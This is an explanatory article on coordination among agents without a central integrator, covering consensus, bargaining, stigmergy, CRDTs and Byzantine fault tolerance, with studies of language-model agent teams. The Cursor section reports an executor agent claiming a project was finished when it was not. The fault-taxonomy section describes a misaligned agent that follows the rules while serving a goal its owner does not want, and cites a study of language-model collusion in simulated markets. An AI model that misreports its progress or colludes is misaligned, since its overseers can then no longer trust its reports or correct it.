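# Coordination among semi-independent agents without a central integrator: consensus, bargaining and stigmergy

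## What it means to coordinate without a central integrator

Coordination without a central integrator is joint action by several agents, none of which has the authority to decide for the rest. Internet routing works this way, because many separate organisations run the networks that carry a message across the world. Ant colonies also forage this way. Engineers face the problem whenever they connect computers, robots or AI programs that belong to different owners. Their three main families of methods are consensus protocols, bargaining, and stigmergy, in which agents respond to marks that others have left in a shared environment.

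*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If one agent's activity makes no difference to another's, there is nothing to coordinate. The definition covers rivals as well as partners, since two competitors who need the same machine have a dependency to manage.

### A yard with no manager

Suppose seven delivery robots share a yard that has too few chargers for all of them to charge at once. Firm A owns robots A1, A2 and A3, firm B owns B1 and B2, and firm C owns C1 and C2. Each robot has access to its own battery level and delivery schedule. Nobody manages the yard, but the robots can message one another and leave marks for the others to find, on a charger or in a shared file.

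Each robot is an agent, meaning a process, robot, program or model that chooses its own actions from its own information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but concedes that the line between an agent and other systems is not always clear. It uses "principal" for the person or organisation an agent acts for, so firm A is the principal of A1. Agents are semi-independent when they decide separately but their results depend on one another. For example, two robots are semi-independent if they need the same charger tonight, whether or not they belong to the same firm, but independent if they are in different cities.

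An integrator is a single participant or component that all work or all decisions must pass through. A yard manager who collected seven charging requests and issued a timetable would be one. Malone and Crowston describe two ways to assign tasks in a computer network. In the first, every machine sends its information to a central decision maker, which assigns the tasks. In the second, a machine with a task broadcasts it, collects bids from the others and picks a bid. Under bidding, each machine assigns only its own tasks, so there is no integrator.

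An agent is dominant if it can impose an outcome on the others. Integrators are often dominant, but an agent can be one without being the other. A clerk who must stamp every request but cannot refuse any is an integrator without being dominant. If A1 could switch off the yard's power, it would be dominant even if no request ever went through it. Leadership can be weaker than either. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce its intended action and the rest follow. No agent has to impose the outcome, because the announcer has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate.

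### The structure that remains

A group without an integrator still has structure, often a lot of it. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup service in which the machines of, say, thirty co-workers store copies of one another's files, with no central authority over what any machine does. The machines run a fixed protocol, and the role of leader rotates so that every machine gets a turn at submitting proposals. A trusted authority controls who may join; among co-workers, this could be a volunteer who hands out a list of cryptographic keys. The volunteer has no say over what members do after they join, so a group can have an integrator for admission and still coordinate everything else without one.

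A shared file is a more borderline case. It is only a place to leave information if any agent can write to it and none has to wait for approval. But if one party controls who may write, and nobody can act without an entry, that party is an integrator, even if the design document calls it something else.

Structure can also develop without anyone planning it. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) argued that any group that stays together for a while will develop a structure, so the only choice is whether to have a formal one as well. Freeman was writing about groups in the women's liberation movement that had rejected formal leaders and rules on principle. In groups without a formal structure, circles of friends ran the group. They talked between meetings, repeated one another's points and knew whose approval mattered. The group could not take away their power because it had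 never granted it.

The essay is based on observations of one political movement, and people form friendships in a way that robots do not. However, the mechanism needs only a private channel and no written rules. A1, A2 and A3 presumably have their own fleet link. If the yard has no rule for how proposals are raised, the three can settle on a plan before B1 learns there is a question, and four other robots then face a finished proposal with three backers. Freeman's remedy was to make the decision-making rules explicit and open to everyone, which limits the informal structure's control but does not abolish the structure.

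### Three problems and three kinds of answer

The robots in the yard face three different problems, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The first is to agree on a single fact or choice. For example, some robots may have seen charger 2 fail while others have seen it work. All seven need to proceed on the same answer, because a timetable that includes charger 2 is incompatible with one that leaves it out. Often it matters little which answer they adopt as long as they all adopt it. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar problem with driving conventions. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American practice of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, against 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. The researchers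 chose the conflicting conventions deliberately, so the failure rate is weak evidence about real roads. But the experiment does show that two agents with a shared goal can still block an emergency vehicle when each follows a sound rule that conflicts with the other's.

The second problem is to settle a conflict of interest. All three firms want the chargers in the hour before the evening deliveries, and exchanging information can't add charging time to that hour. The firms don't share a goal just because every robot "wants the same thing". Hammond and colleagues call preferences symmetric when two agents each want a prize that only one can have, and identical when the two win or lose together. B1 and C1 have symmetric preferences over charger 1. B1 and B2 have closer to identical preferences, if firm B cares only about its total deliveries. When interests partly diverge, Hammond and colleagues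 use "conflict" for any outcome that the parties could have improved for one of them without making another worse off, even if there is no open fighting. A charger that stands empty while B1 and C1 dispute the slot is a conflict in this sense.

The third problem is fitting many pieces of work together. P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* gives the example of engineers who design different parts of one car. The engine and the body have to fit, although nobody designs both. In the yard, A2 has to leave its charger before C2 can dock, C2 needs a clear lane to get there, and each robot has to be out of the gate in time for its first delivery. Even if the robots agree about facts and shares, they can still end up in a jam, because each move depends on several others and no robot has all the information.

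Consensus addresses the problem of agreeing. The word means both a state in which all honest agents (those that follow the protocol) hold the same decision and a protocol that produces that state. Typically, the agents send one another their values, and each applies the same rule, such as a majority vote, to what it has received. Many protocols rely on a quorum, a set of agents large enough that its agreement counts as the group's. The resulting decision need not be fair. If the seven robots voted on who charges first, firm A would need only one ally for a majority, and the firm left out might reasonably decline to take part again.

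In bargaining, parties with conflicting interests exchange offers until they accept one or break off. They have something to bargain over when several possible agreements would leave every party better off than no agreement, and the parties rank those agreements differently. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose that without a deal the robots race for the chargers, and firm B's robots can expect to get forty minutes of charge in total. Firm B then has no reason to accept a deal worth less to it than those forty minutes, even if the division looks equal.

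Stigmergy addresses the problem of fit. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, defines it as coordination in which the trace that one action leaves on a medium stimulates a later action. Examples range from ant pheromone trails to Wikipedia edits. The medium can be any environment, file, board or store where agents leave and read traces. *Stigmergy* describes the trace as both a memory of what agents have done and a signal of what remains to do. If A2 leaves a "free" mark when it moves off charger 1, C2 can act on the mark without a message from A2 or a record of which robot made it.

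The problems and answers do not match one to one. In Malone and Crowston's example, three workshop employees who need the same machine could take turns in order of arrival, keep preassigned time slots, bid for it, or let a manager decide. Order of arrival could run on marks alone, and it would settle a conflict of interest, at least roughly. A bargain among three firms is of little use until all seven robots hold the same version of it, which requires consensus.

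### Safety and liveness

Any coordination scheme should meet two requirements, safety and liveness. In Owicki and Lamport's (1982) wording, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. For a group decision, safety means that the group never decides anything wrong, such as two conflicting timetables, and liveness means that it eventually decides. In the yard, safety requires that no two robots ever dock at the same charger at once, and liveness requires that every robot that asks for a charger eventually gets one.

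Each requirement is easy to satisfy alone. If no robot ever docks, no two robots collide at a charger. If every robot adopts its own timetable as soon as it wakes up, the robots decide quickly but their decisions conflict. Satisfying both requirements is hard. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between them exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it.

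- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards repairs it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that lies in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still happen.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The robots keep to the old timetable until they adopt a new one" combines the safety property that they don't leave the old timetable early with the liveness property that they eventually adopt a new one.

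Under these definitions, "Every robot gets a charger within thirty minutes of asking" is a safety property, even though it concerns progress, because once a robot has waited longer than thirty minutes, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Liveness in the strict sense sets no deadline, so it can't guarantee that a robot gets a charger before its battery dies.

The two demands can also rest on different assumptions. The protocol at the core of Aiyer and colleagues' backup service remains safe however long messages take to arrive, but its liveness holds only in periods when they arrive promptly. The backup service itself needs prompt messages for both safety and liveness, because it guarantees a stored file only until a lease runs out.

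### Four kinds of bad participant

The simplest bad participant is one that has crashed and sends nothing more. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, has lieutenants who receive no order act as though the order were to retreat. This works if the others can detect that a message is missing, which the paper assumes. In a real yard, the other robots can't at first tell whether a silent robot has a dead battery or a slow radio.

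A Byzantine agent may do anything. The name comes from the same 1982 paper, in which generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Such an agent is worse than a silent one because it can send different values to different peers. B1 might tell firm A's robots that charger 2 works and firm C's that it is broken, and the two groups would then plan from conflicting information. Byzantine agents include misconfigured and compromised machines as well as malicious ones. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with ordinary unsigned messages, exact agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the participants are loyal.

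A self-interested agent departs from the protocol if and only if it gains by doing so. C1 might report its battery at 10 per cent when the true figure is 40, to move up the queue. Aiyer and colleagues call such participants rational, and describe a subtler case in which a protocol lets a machine send either the full request or a short notice that it timed out. A selfish machine may send the notice even when there was no delay, and the others would find it hard to prove the notice false. Aiyer and colleagues gave self-interest its own category because the usual treatment of faults depends on a limit to their number. It is reasonable to assume that at most two of seven robots are broken, but much less safe to assume that at most two would cheat for an extra half-hour of charge, since all seven may have the same motive. The designer therefore has to ensure that robots gain more from honesty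 than from cheating.

A misaligned agent follows the protocol but pursues a goal that its principal does not want. Suppose firm B wants its parcels delivered on time, but B2's training rewarded it for never running low on power. Unlike C1, which broke the rules to benefit its owner, B2 asks for slots by the rules, docks when its turn comes and reports its battery correctly. But it spends so much of the evening on a charger that firm B's parcels go out late.

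B2 does not fit the older categories. Aiyer and colleagues count nodes that optimise for some unknown goal as Byzantine, but a Byzantine node is one that may deviate from the protocol, and B2 never does. To its peers, it looks like a model member. A consensus protocol will even protect its influence, because Lamport and colleagues require every loyal participant to use the value that a loyal participant sends. As Hammond and colleagues stress, perfectly aligning each robot with its own firm would not remove the trouble between firms either, since the firms' interests diverge.

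Misalignment is also hard to detect by examining agents one at a time. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models in simulated markets, cites earlier work on how correlated failures and unplanned coordination can arise across a group even when each member complies locally. If all seven robots came from one supplier and shared B2's training, the chargers would be busy all evening, but the yard's records would contain no violations.

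## Deciding whether to do without an integrator, and which scheme to use

Before the three firms choose a scheme for the yard, they should check whether the robots need to wait for one another at all. If they do, the firms should then check whether everyone would trust one of the participants to decide. Consensus, bargaining and stigmergy are for the decisions that remain. Checking in this order avoids running an agreement protocol on information that would have merged without one, or negotiating a bargain between parties who would have accepted a referee.

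### When agents need not wait for one another

Suppose every robot keeps its own list of charger faults and adds a numbered report whenever it sees one. The lists differ for a while, but when two robots are in contact, each takes the union of both lists. All seven lists match once every report has reached every robot. Such a list is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018) defines these types by two properties. An agent can change its copy without coordinating with the others, and any two copies that have received the same updates reach the same state. Almeida (2023), in *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, points out that the order in which updates arrive makes no difference and that the copies remain usable even while the network is split.

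Deletion is harder, because a robot might receive "remove report 12" before report 12 itself. A common solution is to record deletions on a second list, which also only grows, and to count a report as current if it is only on the first. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein, 2019) describes an Amazon shopping cart that works this way. Servers can receive a customer's additions and deletions in any order and still end up with the same cart. Order does matter at checkout, because any update that arrives after the checkout request is lost. In a later design, the customer's device attaches a list of all its earlier updates to the request, so that each server can wait for any that are missing.

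According to the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that extra input never makes it withdraw an output. Formally, a program P is monotonic if P(S) is contained in P(T) whenever the input set S is contained in T. "Coordination" is narrower here than in Malone and Crowston's definition. It covers only the messages that machines would have to exchange even if one of them already held all the data, because that machine could not otherwise know that nothing was missing.

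For example, suppose A2 is waiting for C2 to move, C2 for B1, and B1 for A2. Any robot that has learned these three facts can declare a jam, and no further report about who is waiting will change that conclusion. But a robot that concludes "nobody is waiting for charger 3" could be proved wrong by one late message, so it has to hear from all six others first. Hellerstein makes the same contrast between detecting deadlocks in a database, which needs no coordination, and deleting data that nothing refers to any longer, which does. As a rough guide, agents can act as soon as they learn that something exists, but need to hear from all the others before acting on the belief that it doesn't.

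The original proof covered only a restricted class of database programs. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result to any system that can be described by a table of permitted outputs for each input, even if an input has several. In one of the paper's examples, three voters choose between two candidates, a and b. After two votes for a, anyone can announce that a has won without waiting for the third ballot. After one vote each, the only safe announcement is that there is no result yet. An official who closes the polls at that point makes what Hellerstein calls a commitment, a decision that rules out outcomes not included in any remaining option. Locks and consensus protocols enforce commitments, and an agent that makes no commitment doesn't need them.

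Hellerstein gives two ways to stop agents from making conflicting commitments. The agents can coordinate before one of them chooses, or the designer can allow only one of them ever to make that choice. The second is attractive for the yard because if only the controller in each charger can grant its slots, no two robots can hold the same slot, and the seven robots need no protocol among themselves to prevent it. Each controller is then an integrator for its own charger, but the yard has no integrator for all of them. The firms still have to settle who should get the good slots.

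It can also be better to repair a conflict than to prevent it. In Hellerstein's example, a shop that sells its last item twice can send one customer an apology and a coupon. Likewise, a robot that finds its slot taken could go to another charger, if the detour takes less time than the waiting would have. Relying on repair would be a bad way to handle collisions in the lanes.

### Merged text and incompatible meanings

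A CRDT guarantees that all copies become identical, but not that the merged parts work together. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote parts of the same small web program in a shared CRDT document. No merge failed in 600 trials, half of which had agents working in sequence for comparison. But the merged programs sometimes declared the same thing twice or used incompatible types. Pugachev puts the rate of such conflicts at 5–10 per cent, from a manual check of 60 runs. The same passage gives 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, which can't average to 5–10 per cent, so the frequency of conflicts is uncertain. Working in parallel was 21.1 per cent faster on one task and 39.4 per cent slower on another, partly because parallel agents wrote far more code on the complex tasks.

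Pugachev's agents also used the CRDT to claim tasks. An agent wrote its name beside a task, waited 50 milliseconds, read the entry again, and started work if its name was still there. All copies eventually show the same winner, but updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to spread and 200 at the 95th percentile, so two agents could each see their own name and both start. Because the CRDT may resolve the clash only after both have started, it can't enforce a commitment such as an exclusive claim.

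In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) added a service that rejects a claim on any file another agent already holds. They had pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents build a financial ledger, and a language model graded the results from 0 to 1. Pairs that worked in separate copies, merged at the end, averaged 0.456, below a single agent's 0.544, because one agent's version of a file silently replaced the other's. Pairs that shared a CRDT workspace averaged 0.575, and those that also had the claim service, a message log and instructions to use them averaged 0.669. The difference between the best and worst arrangements is well supported (p = 0.003), but the service's gain over written instructions alone is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero.

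Cho and Lee also give a formula for how often agents collide when they choose independently. If N agents each pick one of K items at random, the probability that at least two pick the same item is

1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If each agent chooses independently and at random, with every option equally likely, the chance that at least two choose the same one is 20 per cent for two agents and five files. For seven robots and ten charging slots it is about 94 per cent, so the yard can't rely on chance to prevent clashes.

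### Whether one participant could decide

Everyone an integrator decides for must accept it, and it must keep up with their requests. Firm A has the most robots and might offer to run the timetable, but firms B and C would have an obvious reason to refuse. Firm A's three robots all have the same principal, so a fleet planner could decide for A1, A2 and A3 without raising that objection. If every firm did this, the yard would have three parties to reconcile instead of seven. It therefore helps to consider trust within each part of the group as well as across the whole.

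Participants can also choose an integrator themselves. In *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), robots that run on language models describe their abilities to one another, and each proposes a division of labour and makes a campaign speech. They then vote for a leader, whose plan guides the team for the whole task, although each robot still picks its own actions. If repeated votes end in ties, a separate referee model chooses the leader, which is a sensible precaution because language-model agents sometimes fail to settle a vote. But the robots all shared one goal, so they had nothing to lose beyond the election itself, whereas firm B could lose its evening deliveries.

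### What teams gain and lose without a coordinator

If a trustworthy integrator is available, whether to use it depends on how much better a coordinated team performs, and the evidence from language-model agents is mixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five architectures. The baseline was a single agent. In the independent architecture, several agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned and reviewed the work, decentralized teams debated until they reached consensus, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator plus some messages between peers. Every architecture had the same total computation budget, so each team member had less computation than a single agent.

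Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they call "trace-level error amplification". With a single agent set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. They credit the orchestrator's checks for the low centralized figure.

These figures measure error amplification, not failure rates. On average, decentralized teams succeeded on 47.7 per cent of tasks, centralized teams on 46.3 per cent, single agents on 46.6 per cent and independent agents on 37.0 per cent. In the study's regression, error amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658). The amplification figures are a reason to avoid teams whose members never check one another's work, but they are much weaker evidence that the checker has to be an orchestrator.

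The type of task mattered far more. The table shows the change in success relative to a single agent on five of the benchmarks.

| Task | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web navigation | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Sequential planning | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

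Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads regulatory news. The planning benchmark involves crafting objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the material and crafted the object in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing. Every kind of team performed 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on this benchmark, so a single agent is usually the better choice for strictly sequential work.

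Kim and colleagues also fitted a model to predict performance from the properties of a task and team. In cross-validation, it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in held-out configurations (R squared 0.373). A simpler version that used only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but these came from benchmarks it had been fitted to.

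One rule of thumb from the study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks with the newest data, but Kim and colleagues treat the regression term behind it as only a directional pattern, because six benchmarks are too few to confirm it. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind current ones. If the rule is right, better models will make teams unnecessary for more tasks.

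Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, studied who assigns the work. Teams of up to five copies of a model completed twenty programming subtasks. In some teams each agent had a fixed list of subtasks from the start, and in others the agents claimed subtasks themselves while exchanging messages. The researchers compared both with Amdahl's law, which limits how much a group can speed up a job. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can be at most

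1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. Five agents could therefore be up to 3.6 times as fast when p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times when p is 0.2.

The preassigned teams had a median speedup of 1.36 over a single agent. The self-assigning teams had a median of 0.88, so they were typically slower than one agent. They also had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for preassigned teams, because agents overwrote one another's files or started subtasks before the prerequisites were finished. But they spent less time waiting for slow agents, since fast agents could pick up work that a slow one had not reached. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 1.42 seconds behind the average, compared with 2.64 seconds in preassigned teams.

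Mieczkowski and colleagues call the preassigned teams centralized, but no agent coordinated them while they worked. The researchers had written the dependencies into the tasks, so they knew all of them when they divided the subtasks before the run. A live coordinator would have to discover the dependencies and spend time reading reports, but it could also reassign a slow agent's work. The experiment therefore shows the value of a good division of work made in advance. Agents without an integrator could get much of that benefit by agreeing on a division once and keeping to it.

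### Cursor's planners and its merge gate

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several of these arrangements in turn. Fortune (2026) reported in January on Cursor's attempt to have hundreds of agents build a web browser. Wilson Lin, who started the project, gave a short account in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and a longer one in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

At first all agents had equal status. They recorded what they were doing in a shared file, with a lock so that only one agent could edit it at a time. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or edited the file without it. The lock slowed twenty agents to the throughput of one to three. Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but even without the lock the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility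 for the hard parts of the browser.

Cursor next gave the agents roles. A planner set out the work, an executor assigned tasks to workers and oversaw them, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. When Cursor merged the planner into the executor, the executor had too many jobs. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and reported the project finished when it wasn't.

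In the design Cursor settled on, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which is then responsible for that part and can divide it further. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that assigned the task. Workers don't communicate with one another.

An earlier version also had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. It soon became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers depended on it, so Cursor removed it and had workers merge their own changes and resolve conflicts themselves. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour during a week-long run, but Cursor had to accept a small, steady rate of errors. When it had required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could stall the whole system while many agents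 tried to fix it at once. Lin suggests letting errors through and having an agent regularly clean up a separate copy for release.

Cursor's final system kept the root planner, and every task descends from it, so this is not a case against all central control. Whoever owns the planning decides who does what before the work starts, and a gate on merging determines what the group accepts afterwards. A group can have either without the other. Cursor's equal agents had neither, and its final design had only the planner. Many open-source software projects do the reverse: volunteers choose their own tasks, but a maintainer has to approve each change.

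Cursor first said that workers could handle conflicts themselves. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, later reports that they are bad at it and tend either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts, and only conflicting changes have to go through it. Cursor also found planners that had unknowingly built the same component twice, and now requires each planner to ensure that no two of its branches decide the same question.

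To test the new system, Cursor had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The new system included many changes besides the neutral agent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that agent. The old run also made commits about seventy times as fast. If the new run kept a steady pace, conflicts per commit fell by roughly half or somewhat more, and most of the drop in total conflicts came from making fewer commits.

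All of this is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no controlled test of the merge gate. The agents also had a single owner, so the case is of little use for judging how rival firms would coordinate. But the distinction between planning and merging also applies to the yard. The firms could let each fleet plan for itself and have one component check the combined timetable for double bookings. B and C would find that much easier to accept than a timetable written by A.

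### Matching the dependency to a scheme

For each remaining dependency, a good first test is whether the agents would still disagree if each knew everything the others knew. If so, their interests conflict and they need to bargain. If better information would end the disagreement, the choice of scheme depends on how much harm would result if two agents acted on different answers for a while. When the harm would be serious, as with two incompatible timetables, the agents need consensus before they act. When they only need a rough shared number, repeatedly averaging their estimates is enough.

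Stigmergy suits work in which an agent can tell from its surroundings what to do next and can easily undo a wrong step. It is a poor way to guarantee exclusive use, since two robots can read the same "free" mark before either has changed it. Language-model agents that can all see the same board may also all choose the same task.

A single yard will usually need several schemes at once. The table starts with the dependencies that need none of the three.

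| Type of dependency | Scheme | In the charging yard |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that only accumulate | A CRDT, with no waiting | Sightings of charger faults |
| Exclusive use of one resource | A single owner for each resource | Each charger's controller grants its own slots |
| Steps in a strict sequence | One agent, or a division fixed in advance | Each robot plans its own route and departure |
| Agents with the same principal | An integrator within that group | Firm A's fleet planner decides for A1, A2 and A3 |
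| One choice that everyone must share | Consensus | Whether tonight's timetable includes charger 2 |
| A number that can be slightly off | Repeated averaging | Expected demand for power this evening |
| A scarce resource with rival claimants | Bargaining | Shares of the hour before the evening deliveries |
| Many small steps that are cheap to correct | Stigmergy | Marks that show which waiting bays are free |

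## Reaching exact agreement when some participants are faulty

Before the seven robots can plan tonight's timetable, they have to agree on whether charger 2 works. A protocol that settles the question has to meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** no two honest robots decide differently.
- **Validity:** if every honest robot starts with the same answer, they decide on that answer.
- **Termination:** every honest robot eventually decides.

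Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Validity rules out useless protocols such as "always leave charger 2 out", under which the robots would agree without consulting anyone.

A Byzantine robot can send different reports to different robots, so the robots have to establish what each of them reported before they take a majority vote. Lamport and colleagues reduce this problem to one sender reporting to several receivers. All honest receivers must settle on the same value, and if the sender is honest, that must be the value it sent. After the robots do this once for each sender, all honest robots have the same list of seven reports and can apply the same rule to it.

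### Three robots and one liar

Suppose only A1, B1 and C1 are in the yard, and B1 reports on charger 2 to the other two. To catch lies, A1 and C1 tell each other what they heard. On Monday B1 is honest and reports "works" to both, but C1 is Byzantine and tells A1 that B1 said "broken". A1 has to settle on "works", because the sender is honest.

On Tuesday B1 is the liar. It reports "works" to A1 and "broken" to C1, and C1 truthfully passes on "broken" to A1. A1 receives exactly the same messages as on Monday, so it settles on "works" again. But C1 has heard "broken" from B1 and "works" from A1, so by the same reasoning it has to settle on "broken", and the two honest robots disagree. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep its story consistent.

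Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof is in Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Until that paper appeared, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

A fourth robot, C2, solves the problem. B1 sends its report to the other three robots. Each of them relays what it received to the other two recipients, then accepts the majority of its three versions. If B1 sends "works" to A1 and "broken" to C1 and C2, all three recipients have one "works" and two "broken", so they agree on "broken". If B1 reports truthfully but C1 relays a false version, A1 and C2 each have two true versions and one false one, so both accept the true report.

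In general, n agents can tolerate f Byzantine ones if and only if n is at least 3f + 1. The three-robot case shows why fewer are not enough. Suppose six robots could tolerate two faulty ones, and three computers each simulated two of the robots. One faulty computer would account for only two faulty robots, so the three computers could tolerate it, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that requiring less precision doesn't help. Three generals, one of them a traitor, can't guarantee to attack within ten minutes of one another and of a loyal commander's chosen time.

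The relaying method extends to larger groups, but the number of messages grows quickly. It takes f + 1 rounds, and the last round needs up to (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − f − 1) messages. For seven robots, two of them faulty, that is 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages to establish one robot's report, or 840 for all seven.

### What the bound assumes

Lamport and colleagues assume that messages arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that it can detect when one is missing. Knowing the sender has to include knowing that two names belong to two different robots, since one party posing as many (a Sybil attack) makes any count of liars meaningless. Detecting a missing message requires a timeout, which in turn requires a known maximum delay and clocks that differ by no more than a known amount.

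Fewer robots are needed if every report carries a signature that nobody else can forge and that stays attached when the report is relayed. If B1 tells A1 "works" and C1 "broken", A1 and C1 can exchange the signed messages and see that B1 has signed contradictory reports. They can then fall back on the same default, so three robots are enough. Signatures let honest robots agree on what a sender reported no matter how many liars there are. If they then take a majority vote on those reports, the honest robots still need to outnumber the liars, which takes 2f + 1 robots for f liars.

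This improvement depends on the timeout, because a signature can prove that B1 sent a message but can't show whether a silent robot has failed or is just slow.

### Quorums in the charging yard

Seven is the smallest group that can tolerate two Byzantine robots without relying on timeouts for safety. Practical protocols for such groups count votes and act when a quorum has voted the same way. In the yard, a quorum has to be five robots. If it were six, the two faulty robots might never vote, and the others would wait forever for the sixth vote. A quorum of four is too small because two groups of four may have only one robot in common, and that robot could be faulty and have voted both ways.

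Any two groups of five among seven robots share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. At most two of the three are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. An honest robot never votes for two conflicting proposals in the same round, so if five robots vote to include charger 2, no five can vote to leave it out in that round, even if the Byzantine robots vote both ways.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) uses the same reasoning to derive the general bound. A group of n agents that can't wait for its f faulty members has to act on n − f votes. Any two sets of n − f agents share at least n − 2f members, of which f may be faulty, so the overlap is certain to include an honest member only if n > 3f. An eighth or ninth robot would therefore add messages without letting the yard tolerate more faults. To tolerate three faults, it would need ten robots.

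One faulty robot beyond the limit is enough to break this protection. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 all lie, perhaps because a bad software update has reached firm A's whole fleet. They vote with B1 and B2 to include charger 2, and with C1 and C2 to leave it out. Each group has five members, so the honest robots of firms B and C reach conflicting decisions.

Also, the bound guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that language-model agents told to reach agreement could fail even when there were few enough liars for a classical protocol to succeed.

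### Why no protocol can always guarantee a decision

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied agreement without timing assumptions. In their model, every message arrives intact and exactly once, but may take any length of time. The agents have no synchronised clocks and can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one. At most one agent crashes, and none sends false information. Even so, no deterministic protocol that always preserves agreement can guarantee that any agent will ever decide, unless the protocol permits only one answer.

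Fischer and colleagues call a state bivalent if both decisions are still possible. Their proof has two steps.

The proof first shows that at least one starting state is bivalent. The starting states can be lined up from "all seven saw charger 2 work" to "all seven saw it fail", with one robot's report changing at each step. If none were bivalent, somewhere in the line there would be two neighbouring states that lead to opposite decisions but differ only in one robot's report, say B2's. But B2 may crash before it sends anything. The other six would then behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

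They then show that, from any bivalent state, the network can deliver any given message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system bivalent. If it couldn't, there would be a state in which delivering the message at once led to one decision and delivering it just after one other step led to the other. But the order of the two steps can't determine the decision. If they happen at different robots, the resulting state is the same in either order. If they happen at the same robot, that robot may crash at that moment, and the others would have to decide without knowing which step came first.

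Because the second step can be repeated forever, an unlucky sequence of delays can leave the robots undecided forever, even though every message is delivered and no robot crashes. The robots remain stuck because they can never rule out that a silent one has crashed.

Such delays may be very unlikely in practice, and Fischer and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't make the problem unsolvable in real systems. They suggest two ways to solve it. One is to require only that the robots decide with probability 1, which allows randomized protocols. For example, robots that see no clear majority could choose their next vote by flipping a coin. If five honest robots each flip a fair coin, all five match in one round out of 16 on average, and the chance that they never match in 100 rounds is about 0.16 per cent. An attacker who controls the delays but can't predict the coins can't reliably keep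 the robots split.

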